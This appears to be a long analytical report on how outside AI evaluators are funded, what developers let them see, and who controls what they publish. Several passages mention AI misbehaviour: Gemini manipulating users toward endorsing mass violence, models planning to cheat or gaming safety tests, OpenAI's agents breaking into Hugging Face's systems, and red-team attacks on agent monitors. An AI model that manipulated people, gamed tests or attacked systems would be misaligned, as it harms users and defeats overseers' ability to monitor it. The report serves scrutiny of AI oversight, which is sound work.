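A non-profit can also take a developer's contract, and the best-known dispute over an evaluator's funding began with such a contract. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, released FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred original and very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch commissioned the problems from mathematicians and kept most of them private so that developers could not train models on them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. The same day, Epoch updated its paper on the benchmark to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

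In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained on LessWrong, an online forum, that Epoch had not told the mathematicians about OpenAI's funding. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and their solutions but had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, said that six mathematicians who had contributed significantly did not know OpenAI would have access that other developers lacked, and that most of them were not sure they would have taken part if they had known.

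No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said that he personally believed the score but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test. In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3, which solved about 10% of the problems. The gap between this result and the December score does not prove misconduct. The released model was not the one from December, and Epoch noted that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different selection of problems. Readers could not tell whether these differences or misconduct explained the gap.

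Besiroglu accepted that Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Epoch published who owned the problems and who could see them, and promised to give future contributors clearer information about funding and access at the start. It also set aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. OpenAI kept ownership of the 300 problems it had commissioned.

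Holding back some problems is more useful to readers than the promise because it gives them a way to check the result. If a model did much better on the problems whose answers OpenAI had than on the ones Epoch held back, readers would have reason to be suspicious. Disclosure in November 2024 would have let the mathematicians decide whether to take part, but it would not have shown whether the 25% score was real.

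### How independent funders give

Funders other than developers mostly give general support, project grants or money through pooled funds, and these forms of funding leave the evaluator with different amounts of freedom.

General support lets an evaluator decide how to spend the money, and it can refuse a developer's unacceptable terms and still pay its staff. A project grant pays for a stated piece of work, so the donor helps to choose the question. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs entrepreneurs' giving, made two project grants for tests of whether models manipulate people. One went to FAR.AI, a research non-profit, which had found that Google's Gemini would try to talk users into endorsing mass violence while refusing the same request made directly. According to Founders Pledge, Google then built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than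 50 percentage points.

In a pooled fund, several donors combine their money and the fund's managers choose who receives it, which weakens the link between any one donor and any one evaluator. METR's first large-scale funding came from the Audacious Project, a collaborative fund housed at TED whose backers include the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott. The money went to a joint project with RAND, a research institute, to build tools for testing models before release. RAND (2024) did not say how the two organizations would divide it. METR also receives money from the pooled funds of Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden.

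| Funder | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, through Good Ventures | Apollo Research | $1,535,480 (June 2023) | Start-up costs |
| Open Philanthropy, through Good Ventures | Apollo Research | $2,178,700 (May 2024) | General support |
| Audacious Project | RAND and METR jointly | About $38 million (October 2024) | Pooled funding for tests before release |
| Founders Pledge | FAR.AI | $500,000 | Manipulation tests for the European AI Office's consortium |
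| Founders Pledge | Apart Research | $200,000 | A six-month task force on manipulation tests |

Developers can also pay into a pooled fund. OpenAI gave about £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million that AISI runs, and said that its money does not influence which projects are selected. The fund pays for research on making AI systems behave as intended, not for assessments of OpenAI, but it is an example of a developer funding researchers it did not pick.

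Scorecards cost less to produce than tests because their authors work mostly from public documents and need almost no computing. Their publishers can often pay for them out of general funds. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the AI Safety Index, received a cryptocurrency gift worth several hundred million dollars in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum.

### Should evaluators take developers' money?

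Supporters of paid contracts point to the amount of work needed. Apollo argued that the response to AI risk needs to be much larger and that a company can grow more easily than a non-profit. OpenAI says that it pays evaluators because the field needs to be well funded and sustainable. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model", but he also doubts that they can be independent of a company if they could lose business by displeasing it.

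METR's experience weakens the argument from scale. Its donors committed more in six months than investors put into Vals AI in its August round, yet METR still could not find enough researchers. With more money from developers, evaluators would be competing for the same few people. A company can offer shares to recruits who might otherwise join a developer for its shares, but that supports raising money from investors more than charging developers fees. Accenture can also draw on many existing staff, which matters if the work is urgent, but a large workforce does not guarantee experience in testing frontier models.

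A written agreement can oblige the evaluator to deliver and the developer to supply what it promised, with or without a fee. These mutual obligations are sometimes given as another argument for paid contracts, but Transluce's unpaid agreement also sets out what OpenAI will provide and lets Transluce take disputes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In the sample clauses that OpenAI published in 2025, most of the duties fall on the evaluator, referred to as the "Supplier".

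Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, call the present funding "brittle and unsustainable". They worry that small assessors will come to depend on the companies they judge, perhaps through regular contracts with a single one. They also write that research on financial auditing shows that such incentives systematically bias findings in management's favour. Reynolds and Francis's results show that the research is more mixed, although the auditors they studied had many more clients than AI evaluators do and so could more easily lose one.

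Donor funding avoids the fee, but donors can lose interest, and some have financial ties to developers. Donations are also small compared with developers' budgets. CNBC notes that the leading developers have raised tens of billions of dollars, so METR's $71 million is well under 1% of what one of them has to spend. It is also odd for charities to pay to check some of the world's best-funded companies.

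Koivula and Tlaie point to an older way for an industry to pay for its own inspections. After a steam boiler explosion killed one person at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, part of what is now a general system of safety inspection in Germany. The businesses paid for the inspections, but no single business employed the inspector. Because the association also insured the boilers, it could lose money if its inspectors missed a fault.

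An AI version would have far fewer members. If the six companies that signed the White House accord shared the cost equally, one company's withdrawal would remove about 17% of the budget, a damaging loss. A levy set by law would remove that threat, but none pays for these evaluations today. Anthropic currently hosts both developer-funded and donor-funded evaluators. It pays for Faculty's staff, while donors pay for the six METR researchers working there.

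## What developers let outside evaluators see, and who decides

Donors pay the six METR researchers who work at Anthropic, but Anthropic decides what those researchers can see. In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers bring outside evaluators into their companies, and Anthropic pledged to give them the same access as an employee. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same, offering "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report republished by Boise State Public Radio.

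The phrase needed a definition, because a new recruit and a head of safety see very different things. Six days later, the signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter supplied one. They asked developers to give embedded evaluators the same relevant systems, data, tools and offices as the senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, and to let them talk to relevant staff candidly and one to one. They allowed an exception only for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. They also asked developers to embed several organisations with different expertise, let evaluators speak directly to the company's board, and not retaliate over unflattering conclusions, for example by suing.

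Some of the signatories lead or work for organisations that would embed evaluators, including Transluce, METR and SecureBio, though everyone signed in a personal capacity. More access would help their own work, but their test is still fair. It is also easy to apply, because it only requires comparing what an evaluator can see with what an employee doing the same job can see.

### How access becomes influence

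An evaluator who values access has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer that grants it. Even if this doesn't influence her, the developer can still affect her findings because it decides what she can examine.

If a company has completed ten training runs and its own monitors flagged bad behaviour in two, an evaluator who examines two runs at random has a 38% chance of seeing at least one flagged run. If the company picks the runs, it can choose two that weren't flagged, and the evaluator's report on them would be accurate but omit the bad behaviour. A company can also choose a run that is likely to show problems. OpenAI picked its largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) for METR to examine, and a very large run seems a likely place to find them. But readers can't compare that run with the ones METR will not see.

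A developer's influence starts with the choice of evaluator. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that experts question evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. A developer could favour evaluators that specialise in risks where it expects to do well.

A developer may also have a say over which individuals take part. Under Transluce's agreement, OpenAI must approve each member of the embedded team and can screen them for problems with security or confidentiality and for conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds, since the team will handle unreleased models. But a company could also use this power to reject a researcher whose last report embarrassed it, and outsiders might never learn the real reason.

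Evaluators may also have little time. SecureBio, for example, got four days to test Astra. A developer can also decline to renew the arrangement, or simply leave the details of the next assessment unsettled for as long as it likes.

### What an evaluator can ask to see

To judge a release, an evaluator needs access to at least the final model. Testing it shows what the model does, but not how it came to behave that way. For that, an evaluator needs checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different points in training. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that outside testers of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as final launch candidates. Comparing checkpoints can show when a behaviour appeared, and might also help to distinguish a model that never learned to deceive from one that learned to and then stopped showing it.

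Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Customers often see only a summary of it. The raw text can show that a model noticed it was taking a test, or that it planned to cheat, even when its answer looks innocent. Transluce will be able to read raw reasoning from a few of OpenAI's models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally.

Training data and records show which behaviour a developer rewarded. Apollo Research intends to check OpenAI's claim that training did not encourage its models to subvert their developers. Nobody could verify this from the models' answers alone, so OpenAI will give Apollo relevant training data and records of its interventions during training.

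Internal documents can show where a company's own experts have doubts. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic supplied the full report and a draft critique of it by an internal team that stress-tests the company's safety work. Anthropic also answered questions in writing and let METR interview key employees, according to METR (2025). METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on evidence that included five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report and answers to more than two dozen questions. In both cases METR could study what Anthropic handed over and ask for more, but could not search the company's files itself.

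Employees can point out things an evaluator would not think to request. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". Internal messages can show things that interviews do not, because staff write them for one another. They also contain personal remarks, legal advice and customers' business, so a company has good reason to hesitate before sharing them with outsiders. According to Von Arx, none of OpenAI's four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages.

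There is some evidence that outsiders with access to internal systems find faults they would otherwise miss. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October, it reported that a METR employee and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, had spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. Ordinary users could not have run either test, because these systems monitor agents working inside the companies.

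### Six days at OpenAI

In late July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, METR published a list of the questions that an outside investigation of such an incident should answer and the access it might require. OpenAI then let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research examine internal records of the attack. They had two days on site at first. OpenAI later invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones.

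The reviewers had too much material to read in the time available, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged have significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The reviewers had little time to correct for this by reading the records themselves.

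Their report in late August still showed the scale of the attack, so even a short visit was worthwhile. The reviewers called the investigation brief. More days would have let them read more, but Greenblatt also said that researchers lack good ways to understand what AI agents are trying to do when many work together.

### Three dismissals

On 8 October three OpenAI safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, said publicly that the company had fired them the week before. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face reviewers, and Balesni said he had also worked on the investigation.

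In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. He said that nobody gave him details or put anything in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". He suspected another motive, saying he had warned colleagues for months that they were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

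Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. The three fired researchers said in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

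Wang said OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove her access afterwards. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) includes her account, which did not involve evaluators, and OpenAI's response to all three. OpenAI said the three had violated its policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also said it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. Its research leaders referred to a "significant breach of trust" beyond anything in the researchers' letter but did not describe it, because they generally keep employment matters private. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

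In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz was sceptical of the company. He pointed to Leopold Aschenbrenner, an earlier employee who said OpenAI had fired him on a pretext after he took security concerns to the board. Mowshowitz also accepted that OpenAI might have good legal and ethical reasons for its silence.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute on this evidence. A company has to be able to punish leaks, and would probably admit fewer evaluators if it couldn't. But the remaining staff had heard two colleagues say they lost their jobs for talking to evaluators, and OpenAI had not said publicly which conversations were safe. That hurts evaluators who rely on candid employees, even if OpenAI acted properly. The three researchers asked the company to explain clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

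They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR. In November OpenAI announced an agreement with METR, but on narrower terms than METR had proposed.

### Anthropic's tiers and OpenAI's four agreements

On 15 October Anthropic announced three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations, those in the middle tier receive more information, and those in the top tier have nearly the same access as an employee. Publishing rights also differ by tier. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. SecureBio is in the lowest. Anthropic said that all its partnerships except the one with METR were at an early stage. Anthropic was also in talks with Hugging Face.

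OpenAI announced its agreements with four assessors on 16 November.

| Evaluator | Task | What it can see | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (six staff) | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | Internal systems roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Information for that review | Narrow scope, which Anthropic may widen afterwards |
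| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six staff, four months) | Assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems | OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to and can withhold information on technical, security or intellectual property grounds |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in one large training run; a second assessment, of monitoring, has only preliminary agreement | Samples of that run's checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records | Less extensive than METR's proposal |
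| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks from early December) | Review OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended | A handful of models, raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents | OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitor and debug training runs | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, not further defined | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

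METR's position at Anthropic comes closest to the Forum's definition, because Anthropic compared METR's access with that of the staff who do the same job. But Anthropic made exceptions that the signatories had not allowed. The exception for model architecture could be important, because an evaluator who relied on a model's written reasoning would need to know if a new design let the model do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

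News reports differ on whether METR cannot see this material or can see it but not publish it. Reuters listed it as off limits, but according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and UA.News, Anthropic could remove similar material from METR's reports.

The two companies differ most over conversations with staff. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended. At OpenAI, Apollo may talk freely only to employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, so an engineer who is not on the list cannot raise a concern with Apollo in confidence. Anthropic's encouragement does not guarantee confidentiality either. The day before Anthropic's announcement,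 METR had asked developers to allow private interviews with staff.

Transluce has an unusually detailed procedure for disputes over access. It raises a disagreement first with its contact at OpenAI, then with the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go directly to the committee. This meets the Forum's request for contact with the board. However, OpenAI decides whether to grant extra access, and Transluce's published terms do not give the committee power to overrule the company.

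OpenAI's agreements give assessors more time than the Hugging Face reviewers had. If Apollo's six staff work full time for four months, they will have about 500 working days at OpenAI between them, compared with the reviewers' 18.

Six people is still a small team for a company of Anthropic's size. Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell, a director at the security company Suzu Labs, objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff, whereas six researchers would spend most of their capacity just keeping up with the documents. Krell was commenting from outside, a day after the announcement, but his point about staffing is hard to dispute. The comparison is also weak because banks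 and nuclear plants cannot choose or dismiss the inspectors stationed with them, whereas Anthropic chose METR and no law obliges it to keep METR there.

### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Transluce wrote that its access for the OpenAI pilot goes beyond what outside evaluators have generally had but is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. This criticism of OpenAI's terms carries particular weight because Transluce negotiated them and hopes to return for a larger assessment in 2027. Its chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, had also signed the Forum's letter two months earlier. He evidently thought that partial access to OpenAI was better than none.

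Von Arx said the four scopes were very narrow and that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees. Korbak wrote on X that Altman's pledge had been "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Korbak had a grievance against OpenAI, which had fired him about six weeks earlier, but he had also run its side of an outside investigation and knew what access it involved.

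Mowshowitz viewed the programme more favourably. He thought OpenAI had chosen credible partners for valuable work that nobody had forced it to allow, but he too concluded that the terms did not meet Altman's commitment. He noted that OpenAI had presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and had not mentioned the pledge of 12 September. The accord is easier to fulfil than the pledge, since ITPro quoted OpenAI describing its commitment under the accord as "independent assessments of our safety controls", which sets no level of access.

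OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors and share what it learns. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurances, wrote that assessors would have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they mattered most for checking its safety claims.

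The point about standards is only partly convincing. AEF-1 and the Forum's letter already existed, though evaluators played a large part in both and neither binds developers. Starting with limited access is a reasonable way to find out whether outsiders can protect secrets, but Anthropic, which has comparable secrets, had announced much broader access for METR a month earlier.

Transluce has promised to publish what extra access it requested, what OpenAI approved or refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Its pilot should end in mid-January 2027.

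## Who controls what evaluators may publish

OpenAI will see Transluce's report on its pilot before the public does, and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Anthropic has similar rights over some of its evaluators' reports. In October 2026 a public dispute began over the extent of these rights.

### The October dispute

In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control", and a few days later OpenAI promised assessors "editorial independence". On 13 October Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that as recently as 5 October both companies had privately wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. The Indian Express republished the story as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared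 that embedded evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. According to one of the two people, the precautions under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR has since made agreements with both companies, so if that bar was adopted, it must apply to individual staff rather than to whole organisations.

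Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text of reports and that it normally redacted confidential information. Anthropic seems to have shifted its position before the story appeared, because one source said its talks with some evaluators had changed by 8 October. It announced its three tiers a week later.

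### Approval, redaction and internal models

Approval before publication is the strongest control because it lets the company block a report entirely. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier work under this rule, though Reuters reported that Anthropic would consider loosening it for SecureBio after its current review. Anthropic's reason is that new evaluators need time to learn how its models operate and to establish a working relationship. This is a sensible reason to limit what a newcomer can see but a weaker one for a veto, since Anthropic could respond publicly to a newcomer's mistakes. The prospect of promotion to a higher tier also increases V, the value of the client's future business, just when the evaluator is writing its first report.

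Reuters saw a contract with a narrower rule, which bars an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. The rule's breadth depends on what the contract treats as confidential, since a company could describe almost anything an evaluator learns there that way.

A redaction right lets the developer cut information from a report without blocking its publication. Anthropic has this right in its agreement with METR, an embedded evaluator. METR can publish without prior approval, and CNA reported that Anthropic's redactions are limited to areas such as customer data. Evaluators in the middle tier have similar rights. Both they and METR can publicly challenge a redaction as long as they do not reveal what it hides. OpenAI's right under the Transluce agreement is broader, because "other non-public information" could describe almost everything an embedded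 evaluator sees. Transluce keeps editorial control over the rest of its report, and its procedure for access disputes also covers redactions.

Transluce accepted a ban on publishing results about internal-only models, although its staff will examine at least one. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete, unredacted findings. If the internal model turned out to deceive its testers, the committee should learn of it, but Transluce could not tell the public.

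### Delay and withdrawal

A developer can also make a report less useful by delaying it. OpenAI has the right to see Transluce's report in advance, and the published terms set no deadline for OpenAI's review. In October METR asked developers to agree to timely publication. METR's large assessment at Anthropic ended on 29 October and the report was published on 5 November, which suggests that even a long and sensitive report does not need months of review. The timing mattered because, according to KSL, Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public later that month.

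A company may be able to withdraw from a joint report. From February to March 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risks from AI agents they use internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* opens with a statement that, except where noted, no participating company had made further redactions important to the conclusions.

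That assurance covers only the companies in the report, not any that withdrew. Suppose five companies join such an exercise, the evaluator finds serious problems at one of them, and that company withdraws after reading the draft. If the evaluator may not mention the withdrawal, the public reads an accurate report on four companies without serious problems. Naming the participants before testing starts would prevent this.

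### The right to say that something is missing

Evaluators who accept redactions usually try to keep the right to tell readers about them. METR negotiates for permission to disclose whether the developer redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Readers can ignore a redaction if they learn that it removed some customers' names and that no conclusion depended on them. If the main conclusion depends on redacted evidence, readers know to treat that conclusion as the evaluator's opinion.

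An early form of this remedy appeared in METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage. Anthropic showed METR the report with and without redactions, and METR commented publicly on Anthropic's choices. When METR reviewed a later Anthropic report in May 2026, it had no specific redactions to comment on, but the report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal research tests and a survey of how staff used AI. METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have left this evidence out. Reviewing redactions does not cover evidence that the developer never put in the report.

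When METR and Redwood Research reported on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI redacted non-public information, and the reviewers also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to its feedback. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also said that they worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. Brundage and colleagues had described this kind of pressure on assessors as a risk, and here two assessors acknowledged it in their own work. They deserve credit for disclosing it, but readers still cannot compare the drafts.

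### How far AI speeds up research at Anthropic

The remedy had its hardest test on 5 November, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know how much Anthropic's models speed up the company's work on better models, because a large speedup could cause dangerous capabilities to emerge suddenly.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team at about two and a half full-time people, or roughly 140 person-days.

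Mowshowitz's commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI) quotes METR's list of what it saw. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute (the computing power used in training), staff numbers, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews on topics fixed in advance, which excluded particularly sensitive ones. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive. This work was separate from the embedded evaluation that Anthropic announced in October, and Anthropic had a much broader right to redact it, covering any non-public information.

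METR's main estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most METR staff on the project accepted the estimate, but some disagreement remained.

Part of the evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different analysis choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

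METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but called this very uncertain. On that estimate, if Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff answered with little effort and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally.

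A ban on reporting about internal models, like the one Transluce accepted, would have prevented METR from publishing its estimate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7 times, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

### What readers can check

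METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, but said Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

| METR's finding | What a reader can check | What a reader has to take on trust |
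|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | How much the figure moves with the method, and how released models score on public benchmarks | The scores of unreleased models |
| Training compute does not explain the rise | Little beyond outsiders' estimates of Anthropic's computing power | Anthropic's own compute records |
| AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration | Whether METR's caution about polls and interviews is reasonable | The interviews and the internal data on research progress |
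| No significant bottleneck is in sight for the next 12 months | Only that METR changed its view several times and is not confident | The analysis of bottlenecks, which Anthropic redacted |

The finding on bottlenecks may matter most for policy, because without a bottleneck the acceleration could reinforce itself. Yet readers can check almost none of the evidence for it. The redactions are a bigger problem because, by METR's account, much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. Another expert who saw the same material might well reach a different conclusion. METR conceded that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

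The redaction right did not keep criticism out of METR's publications. The same day, METR wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's public report from August understated the acceleration, and the evaluators were able to describe every redaction important to their conclusions.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, explained further in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said METR had complete independence to reach its conclusions, many of which matched his own. But he argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up in AI development would expose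 commercially sensitive information and risk giving others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He thought Anthropic had made the right trade-off, though it was still weighing it, and promised that the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

The roadmap argument is serious. If the speed-up comes partly from methods that rivals could copy, publication would spread them irreversibly. But the safety and commercial reasons justify the same redactions, so outsiders cannot tell which reason led to a particular redaction.

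Neither reason prevents Anthropic from showing the full report to people who do not build AI. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting a report at all. He suggested that Congress should subpoena Anthropic for the full version. That would be a stronger check than Transluce's agreement provides, because there the unredacted findings go to a committee within OpenAI's own governance.

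In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) objected that the public had received METR's verdict without the evidence for it. He also noted that the public version of Anthropic's August report said AI had not yet doubled the speed of research, while the private version called it plausible that it had.

### Should the evidence be public?

Six weeks before METR's assessment appeared, Ajeya Cotra argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra works at METR and helped write the Hugging Face report, but she was giving her own views.

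Her argument starts from the immaturity of the science, which has no settled way to measure whether increasingly capable AI systems might try to escape human control. A model may score well on a test of good behaviour because it learned in training to game such tests. Developers' claims about safety are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly, so she thinks it is too early to talk of "auditing" and "verifying". The field lacks evidence, which outside investigators should produce as scientists do, by forming hypotheses and finding ways to test them. Outsiders would still have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but should not have to rely on their judgement on hard scientific questions.

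She expects three benefits. Companies would learn how their competitors handle risk, which they can seldom do privately for legal and social reasons. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from speed than the companies' employees, could help to set standards. And outsiders could judge the evaluators themselves, so a developer would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one. This last benefit makes her argument more credible, since the same scrutiny would also expose METR's own mistakes.

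Investors can accept a financial auditor's opinion without reading the working papers because accounting has detailed standards and a regulator that can inspect the papers and penalise the auditor. AI evaluation has neither, so for now the comparison with auditing supports Cotra's case for publication rather than undermining it. Her case would weaken if such standards appeared, and she thinks publication is part of how the field will get them.

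McCandlish's roadmap argument is harder to answer. Publishing how a company monitors its agents can make rivals safer, but publishing how those agents speed up research can make rivals faster. The November assessment was almost entirely about research speedup. Cotra accepts that intellectual property and limited staff time will keep some evidence out of reports, and notes that the Hugging Face report did not include the reviewers' prompts or code.

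Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), published in the same month as Cotra's essay, asks how to make sure that evaluators' new access produces useful results. METR's two investigations illustrate the title's point. METR's staff spent about eight times as many working days at Anthropic as the Hugging Face reviewers spent at OpenAI, and they saw data that no outsider had seen before. Yet METR warned that readers of the Anthropic report could not properly weigh the evidence for themselves, while Cotra wrote of the Hugging Face report that a careful reader's interpretation was about as good as hers.

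## Conflict-of-interest rules for evaluators and their staff

Readers of METR's November assessment of Anthropic had to rely largely on the evaluators' judgement. One of those evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, according to Bak-Coleman, a researcher who published two critiques of evaluators' independence on 28 November and 3 December 2026. METR takes no money from Anthropic, but that rule binds only the organisation, and its staff could still have conflicts of interest through their careers, savings and families.

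### How personal ties can affect a finding

A person who leaves a developer for an evaluator may keep shares in the developer. If she has $500,000 in shares and a harsh report lowers the company's value by 2%, she loses $10,000. Suppose instead that she has no shares and earns $200,000 a year, and the developer is considering her for a job that pays $800,000 a year. If a harsh report makes the offer 20 percentage points less likely, she loses $120,000 on average in the first year alone.

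These numbers are invented. Shares can matter more than a job for some people, such as an early employee with $20 million in shares, who would lose $400,000 from the same 2% fall. But a single report is unlikely to move a large company's value much, whereas the developer alone decides whom to hire and can react to one person's work.

Other ties create conflicts less directly. An evaluator who recently consulted for a developer may have to assess their own work, which the accountants' code calls a self-review threat. Friendships with the developer's safety team can create what the code calls a familiarity threat. If an evaluator's husband works at the developer, his salary depends on its success.

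A past job at a developer can also make an evaluator too harsh, since people sometimes leave because they have fallen out with the company. Money from a rival also encourages harshness, because a developer that owns part of an evaluator gains from a damaging result about a competitor.

### METR's reasonable-outsider test

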